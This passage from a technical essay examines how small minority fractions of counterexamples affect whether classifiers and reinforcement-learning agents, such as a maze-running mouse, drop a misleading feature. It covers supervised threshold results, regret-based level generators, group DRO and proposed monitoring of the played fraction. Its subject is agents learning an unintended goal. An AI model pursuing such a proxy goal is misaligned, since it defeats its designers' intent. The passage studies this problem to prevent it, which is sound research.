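
Memorisation cannot be the whole explanation, because a small minority can be too weak a signal even when the model never sees the same example twice. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) proved this for a small network in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*.

Each example is a list of d numbers, each 1 or −1. The label is 1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they are the same, a rule known as exclusive or (XOR). The third number, the misleading feature, equals the label in a fraction 1 − m of the examples and its opposite in the rest. The other numbers are random. XOR is harder to learn than the misleading feature because neither of the first two numbers is informative about the label on its own.

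The theorem describes what happens as d grows. Write x ≪ y if x/y tends to 0, and let K be a large constant. The conditions are:

- The network has two layers and trains both on a fresh batch of examples at every step, using ordinary gradient descent on the logistic loss.
- The minority fraction satisfies m ≪ 1/log d.
- The learning rate η lies between log(d)/d^K and 1/log³(d), in the sense of ≪ at both ends.
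- The number of units in the first layer lies between log⁵(d) and d^K in the same sense.
- The initial weights have a scale θ between d^(−K/2) and 1/(log d)^(5K), again in the same sense.
- The batch size is much larger than d log⁶(d)/θ².

After on the order of log(d)/η steps, or slightly fewer for the larger initial weights, accuracy is with high probability at least 1 − d^(−K) on the majority and at most d^(−K) on the minority. Minority accuracy thus tends to 0 as d grows, which is worse than guessing, because the network predicts from the third number, which is always wrong in the minority. A network of this kind can learn XOR in about as many steps without the misleading feature.

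The proof tracks how strongly the network relies on each feature. Reliance on the misleading feature grows exponentially at first. As the network becomes confident about the majority examples, its loss on them shrinks, which weakens the gradient for learning XOR. The minority examples counteract this growth in reliance on the misleading feature, but they stop it only when the network's confidence in that feature reaches 1 − m. If m is small enough, the network does not reach that confidence in the time the theorem covers.

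The condition m ≪ 1/log d describes a limit, so it doesn't give a threshold for any particular d. The theorem also covers training only up to a fixed time, so it doesn't rule out the network learning XOR later. In simulations with d = 100, the misleading feature dominated when m was 10%, but with a large enough minority, some units switched to XOR later in training. The network then classified both groups correctly, although other units kept the misleading feature.

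For a constant m, LaBonte and Muthukumar can so far analyse only an idealised network with one unit. Suppose its reliance on the misleading feature has already settled at √γ, where γ = log((1 − m)/m), and its reliance on XOR starts at a small value s. XOR overtakes the misleading feature after about

log(√γ/s) / (2m(1 − m)γη)

steps. The table applies this formula with s = 0.01 and η = 0.05.

| Minority fraction | Steps until XOR overtakes | Minority examples seen by then, relative to the first row |
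|---|---|---|
| 10% | 250 | 1 |
| 1% | 1,200 | 0.47 |
| 0.1% | 8,100 | 0.32 |

In this model, no minority is too small if training continues long enough with fresh examples. Cutting the minority's share to a hundredth makes training about 32 times as long, but the network needs fewer minority examples in total. On CelebA, by contrast, raising the minority's share helped even though the number of minority images stayed the same. The results differ because a network trained repeatedly on the same images can memorise the exceptions, after which they no longer correct it.

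### What a threshold depends on

Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, came closest to measuring a threshold directly. They began with 200,000 sequences of ten numbers, in which the misleading feature was whether a sequence contained a 2. They replaced between 0 and 50% of the sequences with counterexamples, which contained a 2 but had the opposite label.

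Replacing 0.1% of the training data (200 sequences) eliminated the errors when the true rule was that the sequence contains a 1. When the rule was that the first and last numbers match, the network kept making errors even when counterexamples were a large share of its training data, though it could detect either rule in other test sequences.

Lovering and colleagues explain the difference by how easily a model can extract each feature. To measure this, they train a classifier to detect the feature on progressively more data and add up its errors, measured in bits, so a feature the classifier learns quickly has a low total. The total was about 400 bits for the misleading feature and about 300 for the rule about containing a 1, but 398,000 for the rule about matching numbers.

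They repeated the test with pretrained language models, which had to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones in 20 small datasets. For each dataset, they recorded the lowest share of counterexamples that gave an F-score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) above 0.99. This share tended to be lower when the true feature was easier to extract relative to the misleading one, with a rank correlation of −0.82 for BERT and −0.67 for T5. In some datasets, the models used the true feature without any counterexamples. The researchers did not alter how extractable a feature was, so the link may not be causal.

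A formula from 2026 expresses a similar dependence. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, give the core and misleading features strengths B and S. Majority examples push a network towards the misleading feature and minority examples push it away, so the net push is proportional to (1 − m) − m. The network learns the misleading feature first if S(1 − 2m) > B, which is the same as

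m < ½ (1 − B/S)

If the misleading feature is twice as strong as the core one, the critical minority fraction is 25%. If it is 1.25 times as strong, the fraction is 10%, and if it is no stronger, even a tiny minority is enough. The result covers only early training, under a standard approximation for wide networks. Fazla and Hashemi treat the strengths as unknown, so the formula explains why thresholds vary but can't predict the threshold for a new task.

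Pretraining can change these strengths before the model sees the task. *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting* (2023) describes an earlier finding that retraining only the last layer of a biased classifier, on data with equal-sized groups, does about as well as group DRO. The rest of the network must already have contained usable information about the core feature. The minority can presumably be smaller when only the last layer has to learn which feature to use than when the network has to learn the feature itself.

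In experiments with pretrained models, changing the minority fraction often has a gradual effect. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, derive a formula for a model that trains only a final layer on fixed features. The part of its error due to the misleading feature is proportional to (t − m)²/n, where t and m are the minority fractions in the test and training data and n is the number of training examples, so the error does not suddenly disappear at any value of m. On a test made up entirely of minority examples, raising m from 5% to 10% reduces this part by about 10%, while doubling the training data at the same m halves it.

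In their experiments, the effect of a larger minority depended on the quality of the labels. They trained strong image models on labels from weaker ones and raised the minority fraction in the strong models' data (from 5% to 50% in Waterbirds). The strong models' advantage over the weaker ones grew if the weaker ones had learned from balanced data but shrank if they had learned from biased data, probably because many of the added minority examples then had wrong labels.

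Language models also respond gradually to changes in the mix of training examples. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) studied the model Tülu 3, which adds "I hope it is correct" to its answers to some maths problems, and traced this habit to training examples that contained the phrase. When the researchers varied the number of examples with and without the phrase, the model's use of it rose and fell gradually with the mix.

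A larger minority may also make a model less accurate on ordinary questions. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) fine-tuned two models that answer questions about images, and raised the share of training questions with a misleading visual cue from 0 to 100% in steps of 20 points. Both models improved on kinds of cue they had not trained on, but became less accurate on ordinary questions.

When the response is gradual, setting a threshold requires choosing how much error to accept, as Lovering and colleagues did with their F-score of 0.99. The resulting fraction holds only for a particular model, training method, pair of features, amount of data and training time.

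## Whether supervised thresholds can guide environment design

A designer who knows the supervised results might decide that 10% of the mouse's training mazes should have the cheese outside the corner, because a 10% minority was enough in some image task. That decision rests on an argument:

1. A disambiguating level does for an agent what a minority example does for a classifier, by penalising reliance on the misleading pattern.
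2. Whether the learner gives up the pattern depends on the share of such cases in its training.
3. "Share" means the same thing in both settings.
4. A share that is enough in a supervised task is therefore enough for an agent.

Supervised thresholds vary more than a hundredfold between tasks, so the argument could only work with a threshold from a task that closely matches the agent's. Even then, each premise needs qualifying.

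### A level does not come with its answer

Abdel Sadek and colleagues give the analogy some support. They liken goal misgeneralization to shortcut learning, the problem in supervised learning where a model relies on a misleading feature. They also assume, like researchers who study shortcut learning, that the training signal is reliable in the rare cases that matter.

A photograph of a waterbird on land comes with the label "waterbird", so the model receives the right answer every time it trains on the image, whereas a mouse in a maze gets a reward only if it reaches the cheese. Suppose 10% of the 256 mazes in a batch are disambiguating, and the mouse has one attempt at each with a 1% chance of success. About three in four batches would then contain no success in a disambiguating maze. The mouse can learn from those batches that reaching the corner brings no reward, but not that reaching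 the cheese does.

*SPEED-RL* (2025) analyses the same difficulty in language models trained with reinforcement learning. When a model solves a problem almost never or almost always, the estimate of how to update the model is mostly noise, and further attempts add little. The analysis covers PPO, the algorithm that trains the mouse. A played fraction of 10% can therefore provide much less training signal than a 10% minority of labelled images, especially at the start, when the mouse most needs correcting.

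### Memorisation comes back with replay

A network can memorise 56 photographs of waterbirds on land, after which training on them no longer corrects it. Domain randomization gives the mouse less opportunity to memorise mazes. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' experiments, PPO goes over each batch five times before the program discards the mazes. A threshold measured on a classifier that memorises its minority examples is therefore probably too high for an agent that keeps training on new levels.

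Replay reintroduces some of the risk, because at an α of 0.00001 there may be only about 31 disambiguating mazes to reuse. Once the mouse has memorised a route through each of them, its regret there is zero, so regret no longer gives the generator a basis for replaying them. Group DRO loses its signal in a similar way when a network fits all its training images.

A maze is still harder to memorise than a photograph. It has about 127 open cells, and a mouse that moves with some randomness has to find its way to the cheese from many of them.

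### Why the share alone does not settle the matter

In Sagawa and colleagues' artificial data, a smaller minority group raised worst-group error even in models too small to memorise the minority examples. The minority's share of the data therefore matters, but so do the length of training and the variety of the examples.

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals et al., 2026) describes training a mouse in a version of the cheese task without interior walls. In one set of runs, the cheese appeared at a random location in 60% of episodes and in the top-left corner in the rest. Even with this many random placements, the mouse typically went through a long phase in which it headed for the corner and collected the cheese only if it lay on the way. Later it switched fairly abruptly to going straight to the cheese. A designer who stopped training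 during the earlier phase would have had a mouse with the wrong goal.

These runs used a discount factor of 0.98, which the researchers chose because it produced this sequence most often. With a discount factor of 0.99 and the same 60% share, the mouse skipped the corner-seeking phase. (It first went through a cruder one, moving up or left at random.)

Their theory treats learning as a trade-off between regret and complexity. It describes an idealised learner that weighs all possible policies against the episodes seen so far. A simple policy with higher regret can win at first, and a more complex one with lower regret takes over after roughly n* episodes, where

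n* / log n* = δλ / δG

Here δλ is the difference in complexity between the two policies and δG is the difference in regret. A mouse that takes a shortest path to the corner has no regret when the cheese is there. The regret gap is therefore α × G₁, where G₁ is its average regret in the other episodes. Substituting this, and assuming that δλ does not depend on α, gives

α × n* = (δλ / G₁) × log n*

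The left-hand side is the number of disambiguating episodes the learner needs, which grows only with the logarithm of n*. If δλ/G₁ were 400 (an invented value), the switch at α = 10% would come after about 43,000 episodes, of which 4,300 would be disambiguating. At α = 0.1%, it would come after about 6.3 million, of which 6,300 would be disambiguating. Reducing α by a factor of 100 therefore multiplies the total by almost 150 but the number of disambiguating episodes by only about 1.5.

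This agrees with the long runs in Cheese on a Dish, where one-tenth the share of disambiguating levels worked once training had included a similar number of them. However, Elliott and colleagues have not shown how closely ordinary training follows their idealised learner, and the longer runs helped less at still lower shares.

The variety of examples can matter even when the minority fraction is zero. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, fine-tuned a robot policy on two sets of demonstrations. One set paired camera viewpoint A with instruction C, and the other paired viewpoint B with instruction D. When the robot received instruction D with the camera at viewpoint A, it carried out C.

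Xing and colleagues measure how closely a misleading factor, such as viewpoint, tracks a relevant one, such as the position of an object. For two equally large sets that share no values of either factor, their measure is

4 / (H + 4)

where H adds up the entropy, in bits, of both factors in both sets. If each set has a single viewpoint and a single position, H is 0 and the measure is 1. If each has four equally likely viewpoints and four equally likely positions, H is 8 and the measure falls to a third. No demonstration crosses the two sets in either case, so the minority fraction is 0 throughout. (The viewpoint still identifies the set perfectly, so variety weakens the shortcut without removing it.) Their experiments also linked shortcuts to low variety within sets and to little overlap between them.

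### Levels, steps and episodes

In supervised learning, 10% of the examples is 10% of what the model trains on. In environment design, an agent spends longer in some levels than in others, so one kind of level can make up different shares of the levels, episodes and steps.

Suppose a mouse with the wrong goal finishes ordinary mazes in 20 steps, but waits in the corner of every disambiguating maze until the 128-step limit. The effect on training depends on how the program handles the end of an episode. *JaxUED* (Coward, Beukman and Foerster, 2024) describes a software library in which domain randomization moves the agent to a new level whenever an episode ends. The library's replay methods instead give each level a fixed number of steps, and restart the same level if the agent finishes early.

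If the mouse moves to a new maze after every episode, and a share q of the mazes are disambiguating, their share of the steps is

128q / (128q + 20(1 − q))

If it spends 128 steps in every maze, the share of steps is simply q. But each ordinary maze now supplies 128/20 = 6.4 episodes and each disambiguating maze only one, so the disambiguating share of episodes is

q / (q + 6.4(1 − q))

| Share of levels | Share of steps, if every episode has a new maze | Share of episodes, if every maze gets 128 steps |
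|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.016% |
| 1% | 6.1% | 0.16% |
| 10% | 42% | 1.7% |

A nominal 1% can therefore mean 6% of the mouse's steps or 0.16% of its episodes. The gap closes as the mouse learns. Once it reaches the cheese in 20 steps in every maze, all three shares are equal again, although the mix of mazes has not changed.

None of the three shares (of levels, episodes or steps) clearly corresponds to a minority fraction. Abdel Sadek and colleagues give every maze 128 steps, so the 1% and 10% in their results are shares of both levels and steps, but not of episodes. PPO averages its updates over steps, which favours the share of steps. But if the corner is 12 steps away, the mouse spends the other 116 steps waiting there, and most of those teach it little.

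With an adaptive generator, the share of disambiguating episodes also changes during training. A mouse could see only disambiguating mazes for a tenth of its run and none for the rest, or see them at a steady 10% throughout, and the average share would be the same. Supervised thresholds were measured with a steady share, and nobody appears to have compared how the two schedules affect which goal an agent learns.

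### From a training share to a search rate

An adversary that maximises regret seems to make supervised thresholds unnecessary. Its guarantee doesn't depend on α, and it keeps choosing disambiguating levels for as long as the agent does badly in them, so no one has to decide what share of levels should be disambiguating. The regret-based methods also did better than domain randomization when the dish was more conspicuous.

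Existing generators don't fully achieve this. Nearly every method that Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested stopped working below some base fraction, and even ACCEL with exact regret scores needed α above zero unless its edits could move the cheese.

So a threshold remains, but its meaning has changed. For domain randomization, α has to be large enough for the agent to learn from the levels at that rate. For a generator, α has to be large enough for the search to find some of them and the score to recognise them. Suppose the generator examines N levels in a run, recognises and keeps a share d of the disambiguating ones, and needs K of them. On average it finds enough if

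α ≥ K / (N × d)

ACCEL draws about 1.6 million new mazes in a run and can copy any disambiguating maze it keeps, so finding one might be enough. If the expected number of finds is three, the chance of at least one is 95%. The threshold is then about 2 in a million if the score identifies every disambiguating maze, which is lower than any rate the researchers tested. If the score identifies only one in twenty, the threshold is twenty times as high. Replay can't make copies, so it needs more finds (a larger K) and therefore a larger α for the same N and d.

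N depends on the computing budget, d on the regret estimate, and K on whether the generator can vary the levels it finds, so a supervised minority fraction does not help determine any of them. In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than domain randomization even at base fractions where it must have drawn thousands of disambiguating levels. A larger search would not have helped, because the problem was d.

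The older question still partly applies. Once the generator has found disambiguating levels, the agent still has to play enough of them, and replay can fail because q stays too low. But q now changes with the agent's regret, so a low value may be a symptom of the failure rather than a badly chosen setting.

### Robust optimisation over groups as the closer counterpart

Group DRO is a better supervised analogue for environment design than a fixed minority fraction. Like minimax regret, it concentrates on the worst case, so training determines how much weight the rare cases get. It also made a large difference in Waterbirds while the minority stayed at 5%, much as a regret-based generator can help the mouse without changing α.

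Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, brought the method to language models that learn maths by reinforcement. Their groups need no human labels:

1. The program estimates how often the model solves each problem within eight attempts, and sorts the problems into groups by that rate.
2. It keeps a running average S of the model's loss in each group.
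3. It increases the effect of each problem on the model by a factor that grows exponentially with its group's S.

For three sizes of the Qwen3 model, the chance of solving a benchmark problem within eight attempts rose from 51% to 56%, from 56% to 64%, and from 62% to 68%. In a smaller study on the MATH benchmark, accuracy in the worst-performing group rose from 33.9% to 39.6%.

The comparison with environment design fails in several respects, including what the adversary maximises. Group DRO uses loss, and a group with partly random labels would keep a high loss however well the model learned. Group DRO is therefore more like the return-minimising adversary, which tended to produce unsolvable mazes, than a regret-maximising one.

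Group DRO also starts with examples in every group. Photographs of waterbirds on land are already labeled, so it can sample one at any time, whereas a generator has to search for mazes with the cheese away from its usual location. Panaganti and colleagues' groups don't need labels, but they are based on difficulty, so a disambiguating maze would fall into the same group as a maze that is hard because the route is long.

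Their method reweights the problems in a batch but doesn't change which problems the model sees. When α is 0.001, most batches of 256 mazes contain no disambiguating maze to give extra weight to. Extra weight also doesn't help with a problem the model always fails. The underlying algorithm compares the score of each attempt with the average for that problem, so if every attempt fails, every difference is 0 and stays 0 at any weight. A generator can at least keep such a level and give the agent more attempts at it.

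### A guaranteed floor

A fixed percentage could still be useful as a minimum. The designer would reserve a share f of every batch for disambiguating levels and leave the rest to the generator. The bound for random sampling then applies with f in place of α. With f at 10% and a training error of 0.001, average regret in the reserved levels is at most 0.01, however badly the generator scores the other levels. The reserved share would also keep supplying these mazes after the mouse has learned, when a regret-based generator would stop. However, a tenth of the training may then go to mazes the mouse has already mastered.

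The evidence for setting a floor on the share of disambiguating levels comes from domain randomization, without a generator. A mix with 10% disambiguating levels worked in all three of Abdel Sadek and colleagues' environments. Nobody appears to have tested how combining a floor with a regret-based generator affects the goals agents learn. *Dreaming in Code* uses a similar floor for capability, keeping at least a fifth of the agent's training in the original game.

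But a designer who can reserve disambiguating levels already knows the proxy. For an unknown one, the floor would have to apply to groups that a program forms by itself. Panaganti and colleagues include such a floor in the distribution their adversary calculates:

share of group b = (1 − γ) × exp(ηS_b) / Σⱼ exp(ηS_j) + γ/B

Here B is the number of groups, η sets how strongly the adversary favours high loss, and γ is now the share that the adversary spreads evenly across groups. With ten groups and γ at 0.1, no group would get less than 1%. But the program uses only the exponential term when it adjusts the model, so this minimum does not apply there. Limits on S still keep each group's weight above zero. The experiments do not isolate the effect of either safeguard. A minimum for each difficulty group also would not guarantee that the group includes any disambiguating cases.

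*Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) instead describes the designer's intention as a collection of requirements, each with its own loss function, distribution of situations and threshold τ for acceptable loss. Training tries to minimise the chance that the loss on a randomly chosen requirement exceeds its threshold. In the paper's driving example, avoiding hazards can carry substantial weight even if hazards are rare, and smoother driving on ordinary roads can't make up for failing to avoid them.

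For the mouse, one requirement might be an average regret of at most 0.01 when the cheese is outside the corner. This seems better than fixing a share, because it sets the acceptable error and lets the amount of practice vary. The proposal is theoretical, and someone still has to write the requirements. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua hope that a system that meets many requirements in training will also meet others that weren't used in training, and they show how to check this. Their simplest test, for an accuracy of 0.1 and 95% confidence, needs 3,506 new requirements drawn independently from the full range of what the designer wants. Few designers could supply that many, and the test would not reveal the mouse's mistake if that range omitted the position of the cheese.

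### An alarm on the played fraction

A designer could also monitor q during training, which takes little compute, and investigate if it falls below some value. If q is 1%, ten batches of 256 levels are enough to estimate it with a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points, and a run has thousands of batches.

q has already helped diagnose one failure after the fact, because it did not rise above α in Keys and Chests when the generators had to estimate regret. Panaganti and colleagues track the share and weight of each difficulty group throughout training, so continuous monitoring is practical, but a live alarm for goals is still only a proposal.

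The alarm would need a second measurement, because q also falls when the mouse has learned the right goal. The designer could keep some disambiguating mazes out of the generator's use and regularly test the mouse in them. If q is low and regret in these mazes is high, the generator is not finding or recognising what the mouse needs, whereas low regret alongside a low q is expected once the mouse has learned the right goal.

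A high q can also mislead, because replay may fill most of a batch with copies of one maze. The alarm should therefore also count the distinct disambiguating mazes the mouse has played. If regret is low in the replayed mazes but high in held-out ones, the mouse has probably memorised its routes.

Both the count and the test mazes depend on knowing the proxy, so the alarm cannot warn of one that nobody has noticed.

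### Deciding whether to use a generator

A generator uses extra computation, and the improvement does not always justify it. Coward and colleagues compared methods on maze navigation, counting the steps replay uses to score levels as part of its budget. With equal budgets, domain randomization solved 69% of the test mazes, replay 72% and robust replay 66%. ACCEL solved 72% with a larger budget. These differences are small compared with the variation between runs. When the source mazes had at most 25 walls, domain randomization solved 54%, against 47% and 46% for the two versions of replay. These experiments tested capability, but they show that a generator's benefit should be tested rather than assumed.

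For a known proxy, a designer can run a short experiment to find out whether a generator is needed. The designer would first sample levels from the source and count the disambiguating ones. If none appear among 3,000, their share, α, is probably below 0.1%. The designer would then train with domain randomization at several values of α, including the real one, and measure regret in disambiguating levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' experiments closely resemble this second step. At an α of 1%, they found that a generator was needed in Cheese in the Corner but not in Cheese on a Dish.

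Of the three uses of a number, this one has the most direct evidence, but it relies on a threshold measured in the task itself rather than one borrowed from supervised learning. A designer who can produce enough disambiguating levels to measure that threshold can usually add them to the training mix, and may then not need a generator for that proxy.

The stronger reason to use a generator is to guard against proxies that nobody has thought of, and for those α is unknown. Designers could plant a proxy on purpose, though this is untested. They would add a conspicuous object that nearly always accompanies the true goal, as the dish accompanies the cheese, and make the exceptions rarer until the method no longer corrects the agent. This would give a detection limit for that combination of generator, regret score and training budget. The limit would be only a rough guide to other proxies, since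 changing only the number of channels that showed the dish altered how many exceptions domain randomization needed.
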